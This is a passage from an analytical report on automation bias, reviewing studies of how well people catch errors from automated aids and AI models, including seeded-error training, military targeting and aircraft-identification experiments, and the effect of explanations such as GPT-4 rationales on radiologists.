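Workers with the 95% model caught significantly fewer false positives than those with the 50% model. The trend for false negatives is less clear. Gastelum and colleagues report a steeper decline than for false positives, while Matzen and colleagues see little or no decline, because workers found these errors hard to catch however good the model was. The drop from 67% to 52% in the table is about two standard errors and rests on only four missed letters per worker in the 90% condition, so it could be chance. There is much stronger evidence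 that workers caught a smaller share of false negatives than of false positives, since this holds in every condition that Matzen and colleagues tabulate.

### One look or a full search

A false positive comes with a box, so the worker has to examine one letter. When the model misses a T, there is no box, and she has to examine up to ten letters. She also can't easily tell when she is done, because an image without a T looks the same to her as an image whose T she has overlooked.

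Response times support this explanation. In the lists where all the model's errors were false positives, workers who wrongly accepted them answered faster than those who rejected them. When all the errors were missed Ts, right and wrong answers took about equally long. People seem to accept false positives because they don't look, but they often search for a missed target without finding it. Making a reviewer look at each finding would therefore help more with false positives than with false negatives.

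The boxes also made people worse at finding the Ts that the model missed. Workers without boxes found about 74% of all Ts, but those with boxes found fewer than 70% of the unmarked ones at every level of model accuracy. The real harm was probably larger, because the workers with boxes in this experiment needed a qualification for consistently good work and the unaided workers did not. In three later experiments that dropped this requirement, workers found between 19% and 51% of the unmarked Ts.

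Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting safeguards models to produce more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives, since people correct false positives more easily. The letter search suggests that this may also help people catch a larger share of the errors, perhaps because errors that are easy to notice remind them that the machine can be wrong. With a 90% accurate model, workers caught 50% of the false positives when these made up a third of the model's errors, and 89% when they made up two thirds. Their catch rate for false negatives also rose, from 26% to 44%, though that increase was not statistically significant.

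There is a limit to how many false alarms an institution can accept in exchange for fewer misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer while an imperfect alert warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. One version of the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms per 80 aircraft, and another made four misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots judged conflicts more accurately and steered better with the second version, but complied less with its warnings. Where real conflicts are rare, a sensitive alert produces mostly false alarms, and operators may start to ignore it. In some air traffic control systems, well over half of the alarms may be false.

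### How firm is the decline?

Matzen and colleagues repeated the comparison with workers without the qualification, using lists that each contained only one kind of model error. As the model's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, the share of errors workers caught fell from 78% to 64% for false positives and from 48% to 37% for false negatives. Both trends match the first experiment, but neither the overall effect of model accuracy nor its interaction with the kind of error was statistically significant.

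A better machine may lower the average catch rate by causing more people to stop checking altogether, while the rest check about as well as before. Five workers accepted all or nearly all of the false positives from the 70% model, compared with 11 in a group of roughly 33 who used the 90% model. If the other 22 in that group had caught every false positive, the average would have been about 67%, close to the 64% observed. If so, a team's average catch rate would be a poor guide to how well any one member checks.

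In the last two experiments, which gave workers extra instructions, the catch rate did not fall steadily as the model improved. For false positives, it sometimes rose. Among workers told to watch for every kind of model error, it rose from 49% with the 70% model to 63% with the 90% model. Matzen and colleagues suggest that these workers caught so few errors to begin with that the rate could not always fall further.

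The researchers' screening for careless workers complicates the comparison with unaided people. They dropped anyone who judged fewer than 60% of the images correctly or failed simple attention checks. This removed 21 of the 58 people in the unaided experiment, but only about 13% of those in the three later experiments that had no qualification requirement. A worker who simply copied a 90% accurate model would have scored 90% and stayed in. Careless workers of the kind dropped from the unaided group may therefore account for some of the low catch rates. Institutions have the same difficulty when they assess their own reviewers, because a reviewer who accepts every machine finding looks more accurate as the machine improves.

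There is moderate evidence that people catch a smaller share of a machine's errors when the machine is more reliable, but it comes mainly from people with less at stake than an inspector. Most participants in the Sandia research were online workers, and those in the letter search earned two dollars for the session and had little reason to care about the result. A small group of nuclear experts coped better with errors in a related task.

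### Rare errors need stronger evidence

Research on visual search gives an independent reason to expect the decline. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people often miss targets that seldom appear. In slides on how pathologists identify cancerous blood cells, Trueblood (2022) notes that people miss more targets when targets are very rare and raise more false alarms when targets are very common.

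We would expect this if people demand more evidence for things they think are unlikely. Suppose a reviewer notices an oddity that is ten times as common in wrong findings as in correct ones. If the machine is wrong on 20% of findings, the probability that this one is wrong is 71%. If the machine is wrong on 5%, the probability is 34%, and if it is wrong on 1%, the probability is 9%. A reviewer who overrules the machine whenever she thinks it is probably wrong would do so only in the first case. With the more reliable machines she would catch a smaller share of the errors, even if she read just as carefully and weighed the evidence correctly.

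The reviewer may also search for less time. When nearly every search finds nothing, a short search nearly always gives the right answer, and she gets little feedback from the few cases where it doesn't. A reviewer who sees an oddity and lets it pass may act differently if her institution tells her that missing an error is far worse than overruling a correct finding, but that advice won't help a reviewer who stops searching before she reaches the oddity.

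The letter search differs from this research in that its targets, the Ts, were common, appearing in about 60% of images in most experiments, and only the model's errors became rare. Matzen and colleagues therefore describe their result as reminiscent of the effect of rare targets. They think growing compliance with the model also contributed.

### When one of the two stops helping

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that an aid stops helping when its reliability falls below about 70%, though with a wide margin of error. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75%. Below the threshold, people may keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore.

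In the letter search, workers with a 50% accurate model scored 87% and unaided workers scored 80%, which seems to contradict this, but only the first group held the qualification. Workers without the qualification scored between 80% and 91% overall with a 70% accurate model, depending on the mix of errors and the instructions, so the benefit ranged from nothing to 11 points. The threshold probably also depends on the task, because a bad aid does less damage when people can dismiss a wrong box at a glance than when each false alarm takes an hour to rule out.

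At the other extreme, a machine can be so reliable that the reviewer no longer improves its results. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, and *f* the rate at which she wrongly overturns correct findings. The share of findings that are wrong after her review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Here are two invented machines, each with 1,000 findings.

| | Less reliable machine | More reliable machine |
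|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*e*) | 5% | 1% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 30% | 10% |
| Correct findings overturned (*f*) | 1% | 1% |
| Errors before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 35 | 9 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Errors after review | 44.5 | 18.9 |

Review reduces the first machine's errors from 50 to 44.5 but increases the second machine's from 10 to 18.9. The second machine still gives better results after review. However, an institution concerned only with overall accuracy would do better to accept the second machine's findings without review.

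Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

The left side is the reviewer's probability of overruling a wrong finding divided by her probability of overruling a correct one. It has to exceed 19 for the machine with a 5% error rate and 99 for the machine with a 1% error rate. She can get above 99 by catching more errors or by overruling fewer correct findings. If she catches 10% of the errors, she can overrule no more than about 1 correct finding in 1,000.

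An *f* of 1% is realistic for the letter search. Workers with the 50% accurate model answered correctly on 98.8% of the images where the model was right, so they overturned about 1.2% of its correct findings. At that rate, workers with a model that was wrong on 1% of images could not improve its overall accuracy even if they caught every error. But *f* would probably fall too, because a reviewer who demands stronger evidence before overturning a finding also overturns fewer correct ones.

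The experiment did not include a model that good, and the qualified workers improved on every model they had, though by less as the models got better. They added 37 points to the accuracy of the 50% model, 6 to the 90% model and 2 to the 95% model. Wickens and Colcombe describe a less favourable pattern in earlier work. When an aid was more reliable than the person using it, the two together did better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone.

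The formula counts every error equally, but missing a dangerous model can do far more harm than a false alarm, so even a very reliable machine may need a reviewer. With the better machine, the reviewer catches one error and adds 9.9 by overruling correct findings. Her review therefore reduces total harm when a machine error does more than 9.9 times as much harm as a mistaken overruling.

### Letting reviewers meet failures

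If reviewers miss errors because they rarely see one, an institution can show them more. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while the others were only told that it might fail.

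Participants who had experienced the misses checked more adequately for faults that set off no alarm, and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the system's diagnoses no better than the others and made as many commission errors. They seem to have learned that the alarm could miss faults, but not to have become more sceptical of the system in general. If this holds beyond a small experiment, reviewers need to experience every kind of failure they are supposed to catch during training, and warning them about those failures is a poor substitute.

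A few failures may have a large effect on reviewers. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected people more strongly than a run of good performance did. But the experiment can't show whether one bad experience in training would still influence a reviewer after a year of correct findings.

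In the letter search, workers told to watch for model errors in general caught more of them than workers told only to judge every image correctly. But a specific warning that the model might miss Ts did not help workers find the missed ones. Telling workers that the images without a T were the most important to get right worked better. With the 70% accurate model, workers told this caught 51% of the missed Ts, compared with 28% for workers told that all images mattered equally. They also spent longer on images without boxes, where the missed Ts were.

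Seeded errors can provide such experience throughout a reviewer's working life. Airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn afterwards that the weapon was fictitious. Wolfe and colleagues tested the idea behind this system on newly trained American airport screeners in 2013, using simulated bags. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when threats were rare. When threats became rare again, the screeners still did better than they had at the start. Because they also received feedback during the period of frequent threats, the improvement may not have come from frequency alone. The study did not measure how many real weapons the screeners found at a checkpoint.

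Seeding also raises the error rate that the reviewer faces. If ten of 1,000 findings are wrong, adding 50 seeded errors makes 60 errors in 1,050, or nearly 6%. If this raises her catch rate on real errors from 10% to 30%, while she still overturns 1% of correct findings, she catches three of the ten real errors and introduces 9.9 new ones on average. The results are still worse than the machine's own if all errors count equally. But her review becomes worthwhile once a machine error does 3.3 times as much harm as an error she introduces, compared with 9.9 times without the seeds. The institution should also count how many correct findings she overturns, since expecting seeded errors may lead her to overturn more of them.

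### What seeded errors can measure

Without seeding, an institution would need a long time to learn its reviewers' catch rate. If a machine is wrong on 1% of its findings, reviewers would have to check 5,000 findings to encounter 50 errors. At four hours per check, that would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years for one full-time reviewer. Checking 50 seeded errors would take 200 hours.

The result is still only an estimate. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of *n* seeded errors, the approximate 95% margin either way is

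1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) / *n*).

If a reviewer catches 80% of 50 seeded errors, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true catch rate plausibly lies between 69% and 91%. Halving that margin would require 200 seeded errors. With only ten, which may be all the institution can spare for each reviewer, the margin is about 25 points, too wide to separate a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

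The margin of error covers only chance, and the measured catch rate applies to real errors only if the seeded ones are equally hard to catch. An institution may prefer to seed false positives because they are easy to make and quick to check. Suppose it seeds 40 false positives and ten false negatives, and its reviewer catches 89% of the false positives and 52% of the false negatives, as workers did with the 90% accurate model. Her measured catch rate is about 82%. But she misses nearly half of the false negatives, so if most of the machine's real errors are of that type, 82% overstates the share she will catch.

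## Intelligence analysts, military personnel and the role of expertise

An inspector of AI models would have more in common with an intelligence analyst than with an online worker searching for the letter T. Inspectors and analysts both draw conclusions from incomplete evidence about what a state is doing, and governments may act on those conclusions. But researchers have done little to measure how often working analysts accept a machine's errors.

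In *The Role of Trust and Automation in an Intelligence Analyst Decisional Guidance*, Hoye, Caylor and colleagues (2018) gave 458 participants three simulated intelligence tasks and an automated aid that annotated the text in one of three ways. The abstract does not identify the participants as analysts. Participants who trusted the aid more did better across the tasks. This is little evidence about automation bias, because trusting an aid that is usually right improves performance even for someone who catches none of its errors.

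An aid can also do harm without giving a wrong finding. Zaroukian, Caylor and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory studied software that picks out information from text and marks it for the reader (*Human Interaction with the Output of Information Extraction Systems*). They note that researchers had paid little attention to the analysts who use its output. In one of their experiments, participants understood a text better without the software's markings.

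*A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022) is closer to real intelligence work, but it is a qualitative study of trust and does not measure error rates. Its main finding is that trust in an AI system often depends on other people, such as its developers or the people who use its outputs. An analyst may reasonably trust a tool because she trusts the colleague who built it, but that trust won't help her notice when the tool is wrong about a particular case.

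### Soldiers who followed the machine, and sailors who didn't

There is more evidence on military decisions, though much of it comes from people who are not serving officers. In a 2007 laboratory experiment by Rovira and colleagues, 18 participants made simulated battlefield decisions with an automated aid. Their accuracy fell from 89% to 70% when the aid's advice was wrong, so they still rejected the wrong advice at least 70% of the time.

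Trained soldiers made errors of this kind in the Iraq war of 2003, when Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft in two accidents and killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the function that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. On their account, an error in the automated decision aid set off a series of human and machine failures. The army's practice of defaulting to the automated settings made this easier. A soldier who follows that practice may not be showing a personal bias, and retraining him would not change the practice.

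Rejecting a correct machine finding can be just as deadly as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. Neither this case nor the previous one shows how the people involved would have performed without the machine, but together they show that military training doesn't reliably make people trust machines more or less.

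### Civilians and cadets identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries on a task that a junior soldier might do. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

As people's background in AI increased, their reliance on the AI rose and then levelled off. People with the least background were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little tended to rely on it too much, and those with the most came closest to relying on it appropriately. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge.

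"Background" is a loose measure here. It combined two quiz questions with whether people had heard about AI, written computer code or used AI applications. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the quiz questions correctly, so a high score mostly reflected exposure to AI rather than technical understanding. It also did not measure skill at recognising aircraft.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the public in the earlier 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

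Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten scored rounds, five easy and five hard, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. They gave an answer before seeing the advice. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. The main results come from the easy rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer themselves.

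| | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Rounds in which they followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The estimates in the bottom row adjust for differences between the groups. They are about twice the rates above them because the AI was wrong in only about half the rounds, and participants could follow wrong advice only in those rounds. Even these estimates understate how persuasive the wrong advice was because, with only two possible answers, participants could switch to a wrong one only if their first answer was right. If first answers in the easy rounds were about as accurate as during practice, cadets gave up roughly 11% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public gave up 35%.

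Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, and suggest that their training may be the reason. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so many of the public's switches may have been sensible.

The statistical analysis partly addresses this objection. After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and trust in AI, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's (95% confidence interval about 19% to 81%). But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably doesn't remove all of the difference in skill. The cadets also came from one country and took the test three years later, and fewer than half of those invited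 completed it.

The cadets' knowledge of AI is a less likely explanation. They scored much higher than the public on the background measure, but that measure did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis included the other factors. The public also tended to agree that AI is more accurate than people, while the cadets tended to disagree.

The design also favoured sceptics, because the advice was no better than a coin toss and anyone who could do better than chance was best off ignoring it. The same reluctance to switch would have lowered the cadets' scores if the aid had been right 95% of the time. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, and it was reasonable given what the cadets had been told. But the "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate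 than the others, so adjusting trust to a description of a machine's testing protects a reviewer only to the extent that the description is accurate.

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was about equally common in both groups, at 44% of rounds for the cadets and 45% for the public. These figures probably overstate aversion. The advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so they would mean that people rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching to it, so the count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

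The experiment could not measure omission errors either. Participants could not revise their answer when they received no advice, so the results don't show whether the cadets would also have been better at noticing a problem the machine failed to flag.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI system that supports targeting decisions. 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with the replica.

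The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* examines whether decision-makers would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who is accountable for its errors. Participants judged proposed strikes using intelligence from either AI or human analysts.

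Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in full in *AI for Military Support*, describes the results as strong evidence of algorithm aversion, contrary to widespread fears of automation bias.

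This is useful evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. Shereshevsky is right that legal scholars have often repeated that assumption without testing it. But a lower approval rate for recommendations from AI than for those from human officers doesn't show how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch. Suppose 100 recommended strikes should not go ahead, and reviewers approve 60 of them when a human recommends them and 50 when a machine does. The reviewers are less willing to follow the machine than the human, but they still approve half of the machine's mistaken recommendations.

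The word "aversion" also implies that the participants were making a mistake. A person may be right to hesitate before relying on a machine's output to approve a strike that would kill many civilians. Deciding whether the participants were too cautious would require knowing which strikes were justified, and people disagree about that even when they agree on the facts.

An experiment on stakes in a different military setting had a similar result. In *Differences in Trust Between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, 126 participants chose the safest route for a simulated military convoy while an automated tool and a human gave them conflicting information. As the perceived risk rose, they trusted the human more. They also trusted the automation less as their workload increased, whereas one would expect the opposite if busy people simply hand decisions to a machine. However, the experiment measured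 trust, and overloaded people may follow a machine they don't particularly trust because they have no time to do anything else.

In some situations the machine's advice may have no effect. The Australian Army Research Centre placed people in realistic simulations that required moral decisions about lethal force. When participants trusted what they could see for themselves, input from an AI system made no detectable difference. The researchers caution against assuming that people will always consider an AI system's data.

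During the war in Gaza, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said an AI system called Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. They said officers knew the system was only 90% accurate but spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. Fortune (2024) could not verify these accounts, and the Israeli military said it directs its strikes only at military targets and operatives. Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds-long checks is probably wrong. They cite later reporting that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

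The officers' accounts, even if accurate, would not contradict the experiment. Survey participants have time to think about each strike. To illustrate the difference in scale, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. An officer reviewing those 50 in an eight-hour day would have under ten minutes for each, compared with about 20 hours for each of the 100 over a working year. An officer may distrust the machine and still approve most of its targets if her superiors expect her to keep pace with it. In that case, the commander who set the pace is responsible for the missed errors, which are due more to that pace than to any bias of hers.

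### Does expertise protect?

The military studies, along with some research on other experts, give some reason to hope that trained people will catch errors the public misses. In a Sandia experiment with images of cooling towers, which can indicate a nuclear plant, a model's wrong outputs worsened novices' decisions but not those of a small group of experts. A 2025 survey of studies on AI explanations found weaker automation bias when experts did realistic tasks in their own field.

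A study of a small group can easily miss a real harm, though. If experts reviewed 30 wrong outputs and accepted none, their true rate of accepting such outputs could still be as high as about 10%. Studies with experts and realistic tasks also differ from ordinary laboratory studies in both participants and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much of the protection comes from expertise.

There is also plenty of evidence that expertise does not prevent automation bias. The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning were experienced, as were the breast-screening readers who overlooked more cancers with AI than without it. Even the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

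Much of the conflict goes away if what matters is how well the expert does a particular task compared with the machine. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and the expert and the machine make errors independently. When they disagree, the expert should side with whichever of them is more accurate. The table shows the probability that the machine is right when they disagree.

| Reviewer's accuracy alone | Machine 70% accurate | Machine 90% accurate | Machine 99% accurate |
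|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 68% | 89% | 99% |
| 77% | 41% | 73% | 97% |
| 95% | 11% | 32% | 84% |

A reviewer at the cadets' level should overrule the 70% accurate machine and follow the 90% accurate one. An expert who is right 95% of the time can safely overrule both, but should defer to the 99% accurate machine, even though she will then accept its errors. Expertise therefore protects best against machine errors on tasks that experts find easy. Recognising a cooling tower may well be one of these tasks, but finding a faint cancer is not. Even without the AI's influence, the breast-screening readers missed nearly three in ten of the cancers that the AI missed.

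These probabilities use average accuracy, but an expert who knows where the machine tends to fail can do better than her average suggests. A specialist who has seen a model confuse cooling towers with other large round structures has good reason to overrule it on such an image, however accurate it is in general. This kind of expertise comes from experience with the machine's errors, which even someone with 30 years in the profession may lack.

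It also matters whether the reviewer can settle the question immediately. A person who sees that the aircraft's tail has the wrong shape doesn't need to weigh her accuracy against the machine's, because the shape settles the question. A radiologist who doubts a machine's finding often has to wait for a biopsy. But being able to check is not enough by itself, since the pilots with the false fire warning had other instruments to consult.

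Participants in the West Point experiment had to record their own answer before they saw the machine's advice, so none of them could use the machine in place of their own judgement from the start. Pilots responding to an alarm do not have to record a judgement first. The procedure may therefore partly explain the cadets' good results, though members of the public followed the same procedure and deferred to wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

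The stakes probably lead people to choose the action they would regret less if they were wrong, rather than simply making them more careful. The pilots followed the machine and shut down an engine that might have been on fire, while the Israeli personnel held back from following it when a strike might kill civilians, and both choices looked cautious. The radiologists who ordered extra scans of harmless arteries after an AI had marked them fit this pattern too. The breast-screening readers don't fit it, because with the AI they recalled fewer of the women whose cancers it had missed, even though recalling them was the more cautious choice. So a reviewer's sense of which mistake is worse may decide some cases, but it doesn't reliably protect her from being reassured when the machine has missed something.

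Familiarity with a usually reliable system could make experts trust it too much. The cadets had no history with their adviser, and half of them finished the survey within 12 minutes. Airline pilots work with automated warnings throughout their careers, and those warnings are usually correct. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. The cadets' scepticism might not last through a year of correct advice, but a single session cannot test that.

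General knowledge of AI appears to protect people least. In the nine-country experiment, a little of this knowledge was associated with more reliance on the machine, and among the cadets and their civilian counterparts it made no detectable difference. The physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained errors. A course can teach doctors that language models make mistakes, but they still need enough medical knowledge to recognize when a suggestion is wrong for a particular patient.

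## Explanations and confidence scores

A reviewer who can't tell on her own that a finding is wrong might get help from the machine. The machine can display a confidence score, its estimate of the probability that the finding is right. It can mark where the evidence is, as the blue boxes did in the letter search, or list the features that most influenced its output, such as particular words in a document. A language model can also write a rationale in prose.

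Any of these may help her catch errors or just make her more willing to accept them. The earlier condition for a worthwhile check, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, helps to separate the two effects. An explanation that leads her to the decisive evidence lowers *c*, the time and effort of checking. One that makes an error easier to see raises *d*, the probability that a check reveals it. But an explanation that merely looks competent lowers her estimate of *p*, the probability that the finding is wrong, without reducing the machine's errors, so she checks less and catches fewer of them.

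### Explanations that a reviewer can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the machine's answer. Suppose a machine reports that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze herself or trust the machine. If the machine draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. For example, finding a way to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking once at each link.

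This kind of check can sometimes confirm an answer but not refute it. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the machine's reason fails, but the maze may still have another route. The explanation also has to fit the question. A valid route to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest of three, because the person needs to compare it with the routes to the other two.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with 731 online workers. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

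In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path had no detectable effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions and raised their overall accuracy. The path saves people a long search in a large maze, but it saves almost no effort in a small one, because solving a small maze takes little more effort than checking a path through it.

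The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. When the AI gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation, because they had to trace each step on the maze themselves. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This suggests that people decide whether to check partly by weighing effort against reward, much as Moray argued.

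These experiments show that explanations can improve the catch rate, but the conditions were favourable. Every wrong suggestion came with a path that broke a rule everyone understood. The blue path also depends on software that can detect when a path crosses a wall, and that software could have rejected such a path without human review. Reviewers are most useful where no such automatic test exists, and in those cases the explanation of a wrong finding may contain no visible mistake.

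### Influential words and marked regions

Many explanations list the features that influenced the machine, and such lists are usually harder to use to check its answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI wrongly classes the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so they make the wrong answer look reasonable, and the reader has to read the rest to find the error. Highlighting works better for a question such as where Albert Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source is enough to check the answer.

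Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether highlighting influential words helps people who already see an AI's confidence score. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, including judging whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative. On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89%. Those who also saw the most influential words highlighted reached 88%, which was not a significant difference.

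That average combined two opposite effects. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They had a financial reason to look for its errors, since the largest bonuses required accuracy above 90% and copying the AI would have given them only 84%.

On the book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so a few obvious failures may have made them more careful despite the persuasive highlights. Reviewers who rarely learn the correct answer wouldn't get this protection.

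A marked location is easier to check when the reviewer can judge what is there at a glance, as in the letter search. A box around a shadow on an X-ray also shortens the search, but the doctor still has to decide what the shadow is.

When 220 American physicians judged chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, some saw boxes around the regions that supported the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a typical example of the suggested disease next to the patient's X-ray. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the boxes got 92.8% of diagnoses right, and those who saw the typical example got 85.3% right. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, too close to show a difference. The boxes also led physicians to agree with the AI faster, whether or not it was right. All the advice came with some explanation, so the comparison doesn't show whether either kind was better than none.

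Another common display is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three successive conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant, even though the neurosurgeons had more practice by then.

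Some errors are hard to see in any single case. *An Exploratory Study*, a paper on language models and urology images, reports that clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when Jabbour and colleagues gave them an AI system deliberately biased against groups such as elderly and obese patients. That decline doesn't by itself show whether an explanation could have protected the clinicians. But a doctor looking at one elderly patient's scan, even with the regions that influenced the system marked, may have no way to see that the system errs more often on elderly patients.

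### Written rationales from language models

A written rationale can include facts that a reviewer can check, but it may convince her even if she doesn't check them. In Bansal and colleagues' third task, people answered logic questions from a law-school admission test with an AI that was right 65% of the time. The researchers wrote a short argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. As with the beer reviews, a single argument for the AI's answer lowered accuracy when that answer was wrong. Finding the flaw in such an argument takes much of the reasoning needed to answer the question, so the argument makes the AI's answer only slightly easier to check.

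*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant experiment, with experts and a real language model. The researchers asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, including any errors.

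| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

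Where the last column gives two figures, the first is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the second for those with a wrong explanation. Every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step group came with wrong reasoning.

Only the gain for step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but the last column gives little support for this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% with little or no explanation.

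Some of the benefit came from better advice. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right than in the format with little or no explanation. One case is 5% of the test, so this could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 percentage points that separated the two groups of radiologists. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this excludes the cases where the model's help made the most difference. An analysis of all the cases, adjusted for whether the model's output was correct, still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so it may have had some benefit of its own.

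The most worrying result was that radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses gave its first diagnosis in most of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. Doctors often write such lists to avoid settling on one answer too early. One possible reason for the result is that the first of five ranked options seems to have already been compared with the others. But the seven cases where the list's first diagnosis was wrong may have been more misleading than the four where step-by-step reasoning was wrong. The figures also count radiologists who would have reached the same wrong diagnosis without help.

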